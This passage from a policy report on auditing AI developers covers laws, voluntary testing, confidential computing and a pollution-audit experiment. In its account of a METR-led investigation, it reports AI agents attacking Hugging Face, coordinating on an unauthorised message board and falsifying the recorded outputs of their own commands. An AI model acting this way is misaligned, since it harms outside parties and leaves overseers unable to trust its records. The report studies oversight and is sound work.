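New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services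 will oversee them. Penalties for false statements or missing reports will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A specialist office could become important if it develops enough expertise to notice when a developer's account doesn't make sense. But neither state has given its officials anything like the Commission's right to test a model with access to its internals.

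### Federal measures

No US federal law appears to give an agency the power to inspect a developer's safety evidence before a release. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Its draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it.

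The bill would create a power to halt a model but would do little to help the government learn when to use it. Developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" would be exempt. The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but it began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

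Testing exemptions are sensible because researchers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and shouldn't have to file a report every time they succeed. An exemption would do less harm if it ended as soon as a test affected someone outside the test. SB 53's exemption is narrower than the bill's. SB 53 lists a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as an incident, and exempts it only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour.

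### Government institutes that test by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the two best-known government bodies that test advanced models. UK AISI is part of Britain's technology department, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The US government set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Both bodies rely on voluntary agreements with developers for access to models before release.

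These agreements have produced useful evidence, including UK AISI's findings on Astra and Mythos 5. Government testers can also bring expertise that a company may lack, particularly on weapons and hacking. But a developer can decline testing, offer only a restricted version of the model or send it too late for a thorough test. Neither institute can block a release because of what its tests find.

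It is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. That law applies to drug companies, and it probably also covers a lie that an AI developer tells CAISI during voluntary testing. It does not require the developer to disclose a bad result that nobody has asked about.

Independent testers depend on developers in much the same way. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments use only publicly available information and products. When developers share more, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published some of its terms, which give a clearer idea of what voluntary access involves.

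For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could choose which of its non-public evidence METR made public, but none had editorial control over the public report. Four competitors accepted the same basic terms, so developers can evidently tolerate quite deep access.

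### What METR saw at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how its agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

They could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Few outsiders have seen this many of a leading developer's raw records.

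At first, OpenAI planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the final visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, meant to find every agent that had used the message board, and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

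To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators then took 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, however, so the investigators had a little over 90 percent of the activity itself.

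A drug inspector makes the same kind of comparison between a hospital chart and a trial database. If OpenAI had held back a large share of the transcripts, messages without a matching author would have exposed the gap. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the test was not fully independent, but a company trying to hide something would have had to alter both consistently.

In at least 96 transcripts, the agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own commands, a problem that patient charts don't have. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Someone auditing an AI developer may therefore need to check whether the model, as well as the company, has tampered with the raw records.

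### What METR could not see

The investigators could not run the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from replaying the events under different conditions, which UK AISI was able to do with Mythos 5. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for each set of data.

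OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked them to add the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) confirms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that both were out of scope. These events might have revealed more about OpenAI's management than the week of the attack did.

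Finally, the three investigators had too much material to cover in six days without AI help. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although some of the agents under investigation were copies of the same model. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators checked what they could by hand. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

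### Who controlled what METR published

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and had the rest paraphrased. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

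Wijk and colleagues dealt with this sensibly by stating at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but if OpenAI had quietly deleted an important finding, the investigators would have had to lie or refuse to make the statement.

The investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Their openness makes them more credible, but anyone who needs a company's permission to do the next investigation will feel the same pressure.

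*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* had some independence from OpenAI. It contains plenty that embarrassed the company, including the finding that some 700 agents joined the attack, and OpenAI improved the investigators' access when they complained. A reader who commented on LessWrong's copy that "This cannot be called an independent report in any sense" overstated the problem, but was right that OpenAI could have refused the later visits and can decline to invite anyone next time.

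OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Their findings are good evidence about what the agents did that week, but not an audit of OpenAI's explanation of why its safeguards failed.

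### OpenAI's internal safety cases

In November 2026, OpenAI described a new internal check in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now prepares safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

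The review before staff use is an improvement because the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check only at launch would have missed it. A written argument also requires people to state their assumptions, which makes the weak ones easier to find. A safety case also gives the Commission, which can demand information from developers, a specific document to request.

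But the company that wants to use the model still decides whether the argument is good enough. The FDA's neuroscience office became too attached to the case it had helped to build for Aduhelm, even though it didn't stand to profit from the drug. OpenAI's reviewers may be more careful, but outsiders have no right to read the safety cases, question the reviewers or overrule them.

### How these powers compare with the FDA's

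The table summarises who can do what as of December 2026. New York's rules take effect in January 2027.

| Power | FDA, for a new drug | European Commission, for an advanced AI model | California and New York | UK AISI, CAISI and METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Company must submit all its studies | Yes, on request | Companies must publish frameworks and report incidents; attorneys general can subpoena more | No |
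| Test the product | Recomputes the results from the company's data | Yes, with up to the same access as employees | No | If the developer agrees |
| See raw records | Patient data with the application, other records on inspection | Probably, on request; a few samples routinely from companies that signed the code | By subpoena or in a lawsuit | What the developer provides |
| Question staff | Inspectors speak to staff during visits | No express power | By subpoena | If the developer agrees |
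| Publish findings | Posts its reviews after approval | Yes, but must protect business secrets | Limited mainly to summaries and court filings | Depends on the agreement; OpenAI could redact METR's report |
| Stop a release | Yes, since no drug can go on sale without approval | Can fine a developer that refuses to withdraw a model, and can order an urgent temporary ban | No express power | No |

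## What would an auditor need to see and be allowed to do?

An auditor would need to see every test a developer ran, the transcripts and grading code behind each result, and a log that keeps the earlier version of anything someone changed. The auditor would also need to test the exact version of the model that the public will get, speak to staff in private and publish without the developer's approval. Most of these rights guard against false numbers. Tests that predict little about how a model behaves in real use are a harder problem, because auditors also need evidence from that use. Developers object that deep access would expose their secrets. Secure rooms can protect much of that information today, but the more ambitious technical methods for protecting it have worked only on small models.

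### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want an auditor to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against the relevant standards. They want the auditor to examine the whole company, because a finding about one model can be correct and still mislead. A developer's main product may be well protected while its staff use a riskier research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A small change to a filter or a tool can also make a recent finding out of date.

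One proposal sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. It describes its cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment |
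| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
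| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs on all systems, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the few leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

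An audit at the second level could easily have missed what happened with Tavneos. The auditor would have reproduced some of the company's analyses and got the same p-value as ChemoCentryx. A sample of internal records might or might not have included the checklist from the first database lock. Leading developers should therefore grant some rights from the higher levels now, where those are easy to grant. For example, developers can provide a complete list of test runs without having an auditor stay for years.

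The proposal has limits, most of which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. It mainly concerns developers who keep their models' weights private, and it assumes a Western legal setting. It also relies on other institutions, such as whistleblower protection, and on detailed safety standards that mostly don't exist yet. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't undermine their account of what an auditor can learn from each kind of access.

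### Nine rights

The table lists the rights an auditor would need, based on the failures in the drug cases and in AI testing. The last column shows whether each right mainly helps against false numbers or weak surrogates, which are accurate measurements that predict little.

| Right | A failure it addresses | Mainly helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of tests and pass marks before testing | The FDA turned to plaque after Aduhelm's clinical results had failed to persuade its advisers | False numbers |
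| A list of every run and analysis | ChemoCentryx left out its first analysis | False numbers |
| Tamper-evident logs that keep earlier versions | The FDA saw only the second version of the Tavneos outcomes | False numbers |
| Raw transcripts and grading code | OpenAI misconfigured a medical test and corrected the scores after release | False numbers |
| The auditor's own tests on the exact release version | Meta advertised a score from a version of Llama 4 that it had not released | Both |
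| Records of incidents after release | Nobody has published a comparison of safety scores with later harm | Weak surrogates |
| Private interviews and protected reporting | The Tavneos re-judging came to light through a lawsuit | False numbers |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could remove non-public details from METR's report | Both |
| A duty to correct the record | ChemoCentryx never told the FDA about the first result | Both |

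The Aduhelm case is an imperfect example of the problem registration addresses, because plaque was a real measurement and the agency disclosed that it was relying on this measure. But choosing an endpoint after seeing which one worked distorts the evidence in much the same way as choosing the best of several runs.

### Registering tests and listing every run

Before testing starts, the developer would give the auditor a dated document that specifies the model version, the tests, the number of runs, the grading method and the passing score. It should also explain when somebody may regrade or discount a result, as Anthropic did with its test of online influence campaigns.

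Registration shouldn't stop testers from exploring. Brundage and colleagues think loosely structured attempts to break a model are essential for finding new weaknesses, and nobody can register those attempts in detail. The developer can report weaknesses found this way separately, and the auditor can then run a registered test on any that seem important.

A developer could still run the tests in private, look at the scores and then register the tests. ChemoCentryx's analysis plan predated both database locks, but that didn't help the FDA discover the missing result. The auditor also needs a list of every run, including those that crashed, with the reason for each repeat.

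Checking that the list is complete is difficult. One method is compute accounting, or tracking what a company uses its chips for. Suppose a developer declares one test run that took 1,000 chip-hours, but the records show that its evaluation team used 5,000. The auditor can ask what the other 4,000 were for. But a safety test needs little computing power compared with training a large model, so a determined company could hide a run under another project.

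Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing largely on trust. They also recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as is established practice in financial auditing. Without this practice, a developer with a bad result would do better to withhold the record than to show it.

### Logs, transcripts and the limits of sampling

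A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change old entries unnoticed. A function called a hash turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry in the log contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if somebody edits entry 50, it no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 51.

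A company that controls the whole log could hide the edit by recalculating every later entry. To prevent this, the company would send the auditor the latest fingerprint every day. The auditor wouldn't have to read anything then, but could later check whether the log still matches the fingerprints.

Preserving the earlier version matters more than the size of the auditor's sample. In the Tavneos trial, nine of 331 patients had at least one outcome changed. If an auditor chooses *n* patients at random, the chance of including at least one of the nine is

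1 − C(322, *n*) / C(331, *n*)

where C(*a*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* patients from *a*. The fraction is the chance that the sample misses all nine. A sample of 30 patients includes at least one of them with a probability of about 58 percent, and a sample of 100 with a probability of about 96 percent. Only five patients' changes affected the result at week 52. A sample of 100 would include at least one of those five about 84 percent of the time.

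These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a changed outcome. The second Tavneos database matched the company's report, so sampling helps only if the earlier version still exists to compare it with. If the auditor has both versions, a computer can compare every record in seconds, and sampling can be kept for checks that need human judgement.

Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare problems. In OpenAI's test on past staff tasks, the automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 responses as serious misbehaviour. If it missed another 34, an auditor who read 1,000 unflagged transcripts at random would have only about a 47 percent chance of finding even one of them. A better method would be for a different AI model to rank the transcripts by how suspicious they look and for the auditor to read the top few hundred, plus a random sample of the rest as a rough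 check on the ranking.

The auditor also needs the grading code and its settings to regrade the answers and look for mistakes like OpenAI's before a release. But even a tamper-evident log can't show that an entry was true when the system recorded it. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had faked some of the outputs of their own commands, and such a log would have preserved the fake outputs.

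### Testing what the public will get

A developer could report every number honestly and still rely on tests that predict little. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, proposes asking what the claim is, what the test measured, and what evidence connects the two. OpenAI's off-limits server test, for example, measured whether Astra would attack two planted services, but users want to know whether it will respect limits on their own systems.

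Auditors can narrow this gap by choosing their own tests. They should run them on the exact version of the model the developer will release, with the same filters, tools and instructions, and also on a version without safeguards. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the developer would promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's questions without permission. The auditor could also hide distinctive strings of text among the questions and later check whether a new model had learned them.

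Even a perfect result on such tests has a limited meaning. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

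The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor repeats 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given scenario, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as 100. The upper limit then rises to about 3 percent.

More importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose one in 20 real tasks is of a kind the auditor never tested, and the model fails on 10 percent of these. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5 percent, five times the calculated limit.

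### How much access to the model's internals helps

If a model recognises tests, running more trials won't make the test conditions match real use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access, meaning they can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The think tank IAPS says in *Evaluation Awareness* that evaluators currently lack the time and access to test models rigorously, and it also wants developers to keep the chain of thought readable.

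*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used simulated audits to measure how much this kind of access helps an auditor. In one experiment, the researchers trained 1,500 small models that sort inputs into two categories. A simulated developer sometimes reported a model's response to a different input instead of its real one, and another AI model, acting as the auditor, had to detect the swaps. The researchers varied how many queries the auditor could make, the size of the auditor's model and how many of the target's internal layers it could see.

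Seeing the internal layers made the decisive difference in detecting the swaps. But more queries and a larger auditing model helped more than seeing these layers when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. In a third experiment, the auditor tried to detect lies told by four large language models. Only the first internal layer it gained access to made a crucial difference. More access did not always help the auditor detect kinds of lies it had not trained on.

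Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can sometimes trade one resource for another, such as more queries for less access. Their results suggest this is reasonable when the auditor wants to measure a rate, but risky when the auditor suspects the developer of substituting results. The experiment used much simpler models than Astra, and the researchers knew the right answers, so nobody should treat its results as exact requirements for a real audit.

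White-box tests are still surrogates for real-world harm. To validate any of these tests, auditors need records of what happened after each model's release, and they would have to adjust for how many people used the model and for what.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Those logs would probably help an auditor judge weak surrogates more than another thousand test transcripts would.

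### Questioning staff

Records often show that somebody repeated a test but not why. An auditor could ask several people separately whether anyone had run the test before the run reported in the system card. In the Tavneos case, asking Medpace's data staff or the outside statistician a similar question would probably have exposed the first analysis, unless the people asked had lied.

Staff are more likely to answer candidly when no manager is in the room. In a 2026 open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, more than 100 researchers and other specialists called on developers to let evaluators speak one-on-one with relevant staff. They also wanted evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

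Written answers also help, because someone is accountable for them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. But ChemoCentryx also answered the FDA's question in writing, so an auditor should check important answers against the logs.

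An employee who knows about a missing run also needs a safe way to tell the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels and rewards for people who reveal serious omissions. Rewards may encourage some people to exaggerate, but an auditor with access to the logs can check their claims.

Auditors also need protection, since a developer might sue over a report that lowers its share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for audits done in good faith, but warn against making it so broad that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable when something goes wrong.

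### Publishing and correcting

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in private talks both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*, 2026).

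*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators decide for themselves what to publish, but that reports from firms new to its models need its approval at first. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek a veto over entire reports but normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators are free to disclose any substantial redactions.

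OpenAI's approach is closer to what an audit requires. A company with a right of approval can block an embarrassing finding without giving a reason, and new auditing firms are least able to resist. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would permit only a time-limited process for removing details, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

"Intellectual property" could still cover a lot. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies value most can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. A workable rule might give the developer two weeks to mark passages it wants withheld and state a reason for each, and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes. The auditor would then disclose what kind of information was missing and whether it affected the conclusions. The developer should also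 be able to correct factual mistakes and add a reply.

Auditors should have the same duty as developers to correct the record. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that several organisations revised their accounts of the attack, and argues that revising an account is a failure only when it is done silently. A dated correction keeps a record of what an organisation knew, what changed and why. It should include the old figure, which OpenAI left out of its note on Astra's medical scores, and state whether the error affects the case for release.

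Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions automatically lapse, or at least be downgraded, when something they depend on changes, such as the model version or its safeguards. This would prevent a developer from citing an old audit for a very different product. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count, and if every small update triggered a review, reviews would take up most of auditors' time.

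### Secure rooms and on-site review

Developers have good reasons to guard some of this material. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the safeguards, which would endanger the public as well as the company. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals.

Companies already share sensitive information before a merger in "clean rooms", which are isolated spaces or computer systems where a small approved team can examine it. For an AI audit, the developer would put the logs, documents and a working copy of the model on machines without an outside connection. Auditors who had signed confidentiality agreements would come to the site or use monitored company laptops. They could run tests and take notes, and somebody would check the notes for secrets before the auditors took them out of the room.

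The METR-led investigation at OpenAI is the best recent test of on-site review, since the investigators read raw transcripts on the premises and still published a critical report. But investigators working on-site can't be sure that the developer has shown them everything, and OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete.

Reuters reports that one precaution under discussion is for the developer's staff to watch evaluators while they work. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but the observers would also see the test questions, and employees would be less likely to talk openly. Brundage and colleagues want a testing environment that the developer can neither observe nor influence. Preventing leaks is compatible with this if the developer checks only what leaves that environment.

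Another proposal would stop evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. This would be a modest restriction if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would hinder comparisons between developers like the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses special hardware so that the auditor never sees the model and the developer never sees the test. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A test would work roughly like this:

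1. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test questions.
2. Both sides inspect and approve a program that will run the test and release only certain results, such as the overall score.
3. The enclave loads the program, and the chip issues a signed statement containing the program's fingerprint.
4. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved, then sends its decryption key to the enclave.
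5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, which releases the agreed results and nothing else.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips. The trial is encouraging because it involved a leading developer and a government tester, but it used only small systems that were not commercial products. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the method must become much more efficient before it can handle the most advanced models.

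Even at full scale, the method would prove only that a particular program ran on particular files. It can't show that the questions were good, or that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker and hope nobody has found a way to break into the enclave. If the enclave releases only a score, the auditor can't read the transcripts, so the method suits a narrow test better than an open-ended investigation.

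### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove that files haven't changed since an earlier date, without revealing them in the meantime. Before testing, the developer calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights, filters and settings, together with a secret random number that prevents anyone from guessing the contents. It gives the auditor only the fingerprint. At release, the developer gives an inspector in a secure room access to the files and the number, and the inspector recalculates the fingerprint. If the two fingerprints match, the files are the same as they were before testing.

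Auditors could commit to their test questions in the same way, so that a developer couldn't accuse them of changing the test after a bad result. A developer could also commit to the pass marks and keep them private until the results were in.

A match doesn't prove that the public product runs on those files. To check, the auditor could send many questions to both the audited model and the public one and compare the statistical patterns in their answers. Brundage and colleagues include such "signatures" in their second level of assurance, but caution that little research has examined whether they would reveal a change to a filter or the model's standing instructions. A commitment also can't reveal a model that the developer never mentioned.

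Zero-knowledge proofs go further than commitments. They let someone prove a statement about secret data, such as that a committed model reached a certain score, without revealing anything else. Researchers are working on such proofs for properties like privacy and fairness, but they still require too much computation to be practical at scale.

### Cost and delay

Developers' reported objections are mostly about secrecy, and no leading company appears to have published an estimate of how much an audit would cost it or delay a release. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second level might cost $1 million, a trivial sum for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. That fee excludes the developer's staff time and perhaps the computing power, which was worth about $400,000 in the METR investigation.

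Delay could cost far more than the audit. If a new model would raise the same company's revenue by 10 percent, each month of waiting would cost it about $330 million. Anthropic released a new version of its top model about three months after Fable 5, so an audit that began only when a model was finished, and then took several months, might end after the next model was ready.

Much of an audit can happen before the model is finished. Auditors can examine logs, interview staff and review a company's procedures throughout the year, and the developer can register its tests while the model is still in training. Only the tests on the release version and a check of the final results have to wait. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, quotes a warning that government reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks" and not turn into a "bloated bureaucracy".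 In a few days, auditors could do little more than repeat the developer's own tests, but a few weeks would be a large improvement on the three days Apollo had with Astra.

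## Who should choose the auditor, and who should decide on release?

Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditor. In an experiment with pollution auditors in India, that change, combined with random repeat measurements, cut false reports by about 80 percent. Nobody has run a similar experiment on who should decide whether an AI model goes on sale. Some people want a regulator to approve each model first, as the FDA does with drugs. Others want the government to be able to block only dangerous work, or would rely on public disclosure and lawsuits. They disagree most about what should happen when nobody knows whether a model is safe, which is usually the case with today's tests.

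### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so an audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports.

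Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them into a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of the work.
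- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting it. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took the samples.

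Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It did use those penalties, cutting off water or electricity at about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had ignored them.

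Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had no randomised comparison for it. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat measurements do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired, and a plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the auditor's work.

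### How AI developers choose their evaluators

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators are funded by philanthropy and payments from developers. The evaluators' contracts are confidential, and sometimes the public never learns who did the testing.

Access may be a bigger problem here than money. METR's investigators took no fee from OpenAI but still felt some pressure not to risk future invitations.

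Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, forbids payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues think this is too weak, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to win the next contract. In January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year towards other ways of paying auditors. With a few weeks of the year left, developers still seem to choose and pay most of their evaluators.

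The alternatives include payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. A levy would be closest to Gujarat's central fund, and it could be very small. With a levy of 0.01 percent of revenue, a developer that takes in $40 billion a year would pay $4 million, about four times the minimum estimate for an audit at the second assurance level.

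A shared fund would also help because AI auditors have so few clients that they may depend too much on each one's fees. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An AI auditor paid equally by five leading developers and no one else would get 20 percent from each.

Random assignment is harder to copy in AI because there are few qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced models, and their organisations specialise in areas such as deception or biological risks. Many experts also own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar people with a direct stake in the audited company from leading an audit, but let them help if they disclose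 the stake. Still, even a lottery between two or three qualified teams would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

Anthropic has proposed something similar. Its June 2026 framework, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping". The developer would apparently still pay for the evaluation. If the system assigned evaluators, rather than only publishing ratings for developers to choose from, it would remove much of the pressure to please the client.

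Repeat checks may be the easiest part to adopt. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model and compare the scores. This would expose an auditor that invented or skewed its results, but not a test that predicts little, since both teams would get the same misleading score.

None of this works if a developer can refuse the assigned auditor. Factories in Gujarat risked closure if they submitted no audit, yet about three in ten submitted none in a given year, often because they claimed to be exempt.

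### A regulator can also get too close

Biogen didn't choose its reviewers at the FDA, but the agency's neuroscience office still became attached to the company's case after a year of joint work. Moving audits into a government agency would therefore solve only part of the problem. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds two older concerns about the FDA: staff move between the agency and the industry, and company fees help pay for drug reviews. The FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay, which gives them some leverage.

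Evaluators who work inside an AI company would face a similar risk. They would learn things that a visiting auditor couldn't, but they would also spend every day with the people whose work they judge. Rotating them regularly would reduce the risk, as would leaving the final judgement to people who had never worked at the company. Similarly, an auditor who has helped a developer write its safety case shouldn't then decide whether the case is good enough.

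Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Gujarat's rules allowed a similar penalty, but it had little effect while nobody was repeating the auditors' measurements.

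### Approval before release

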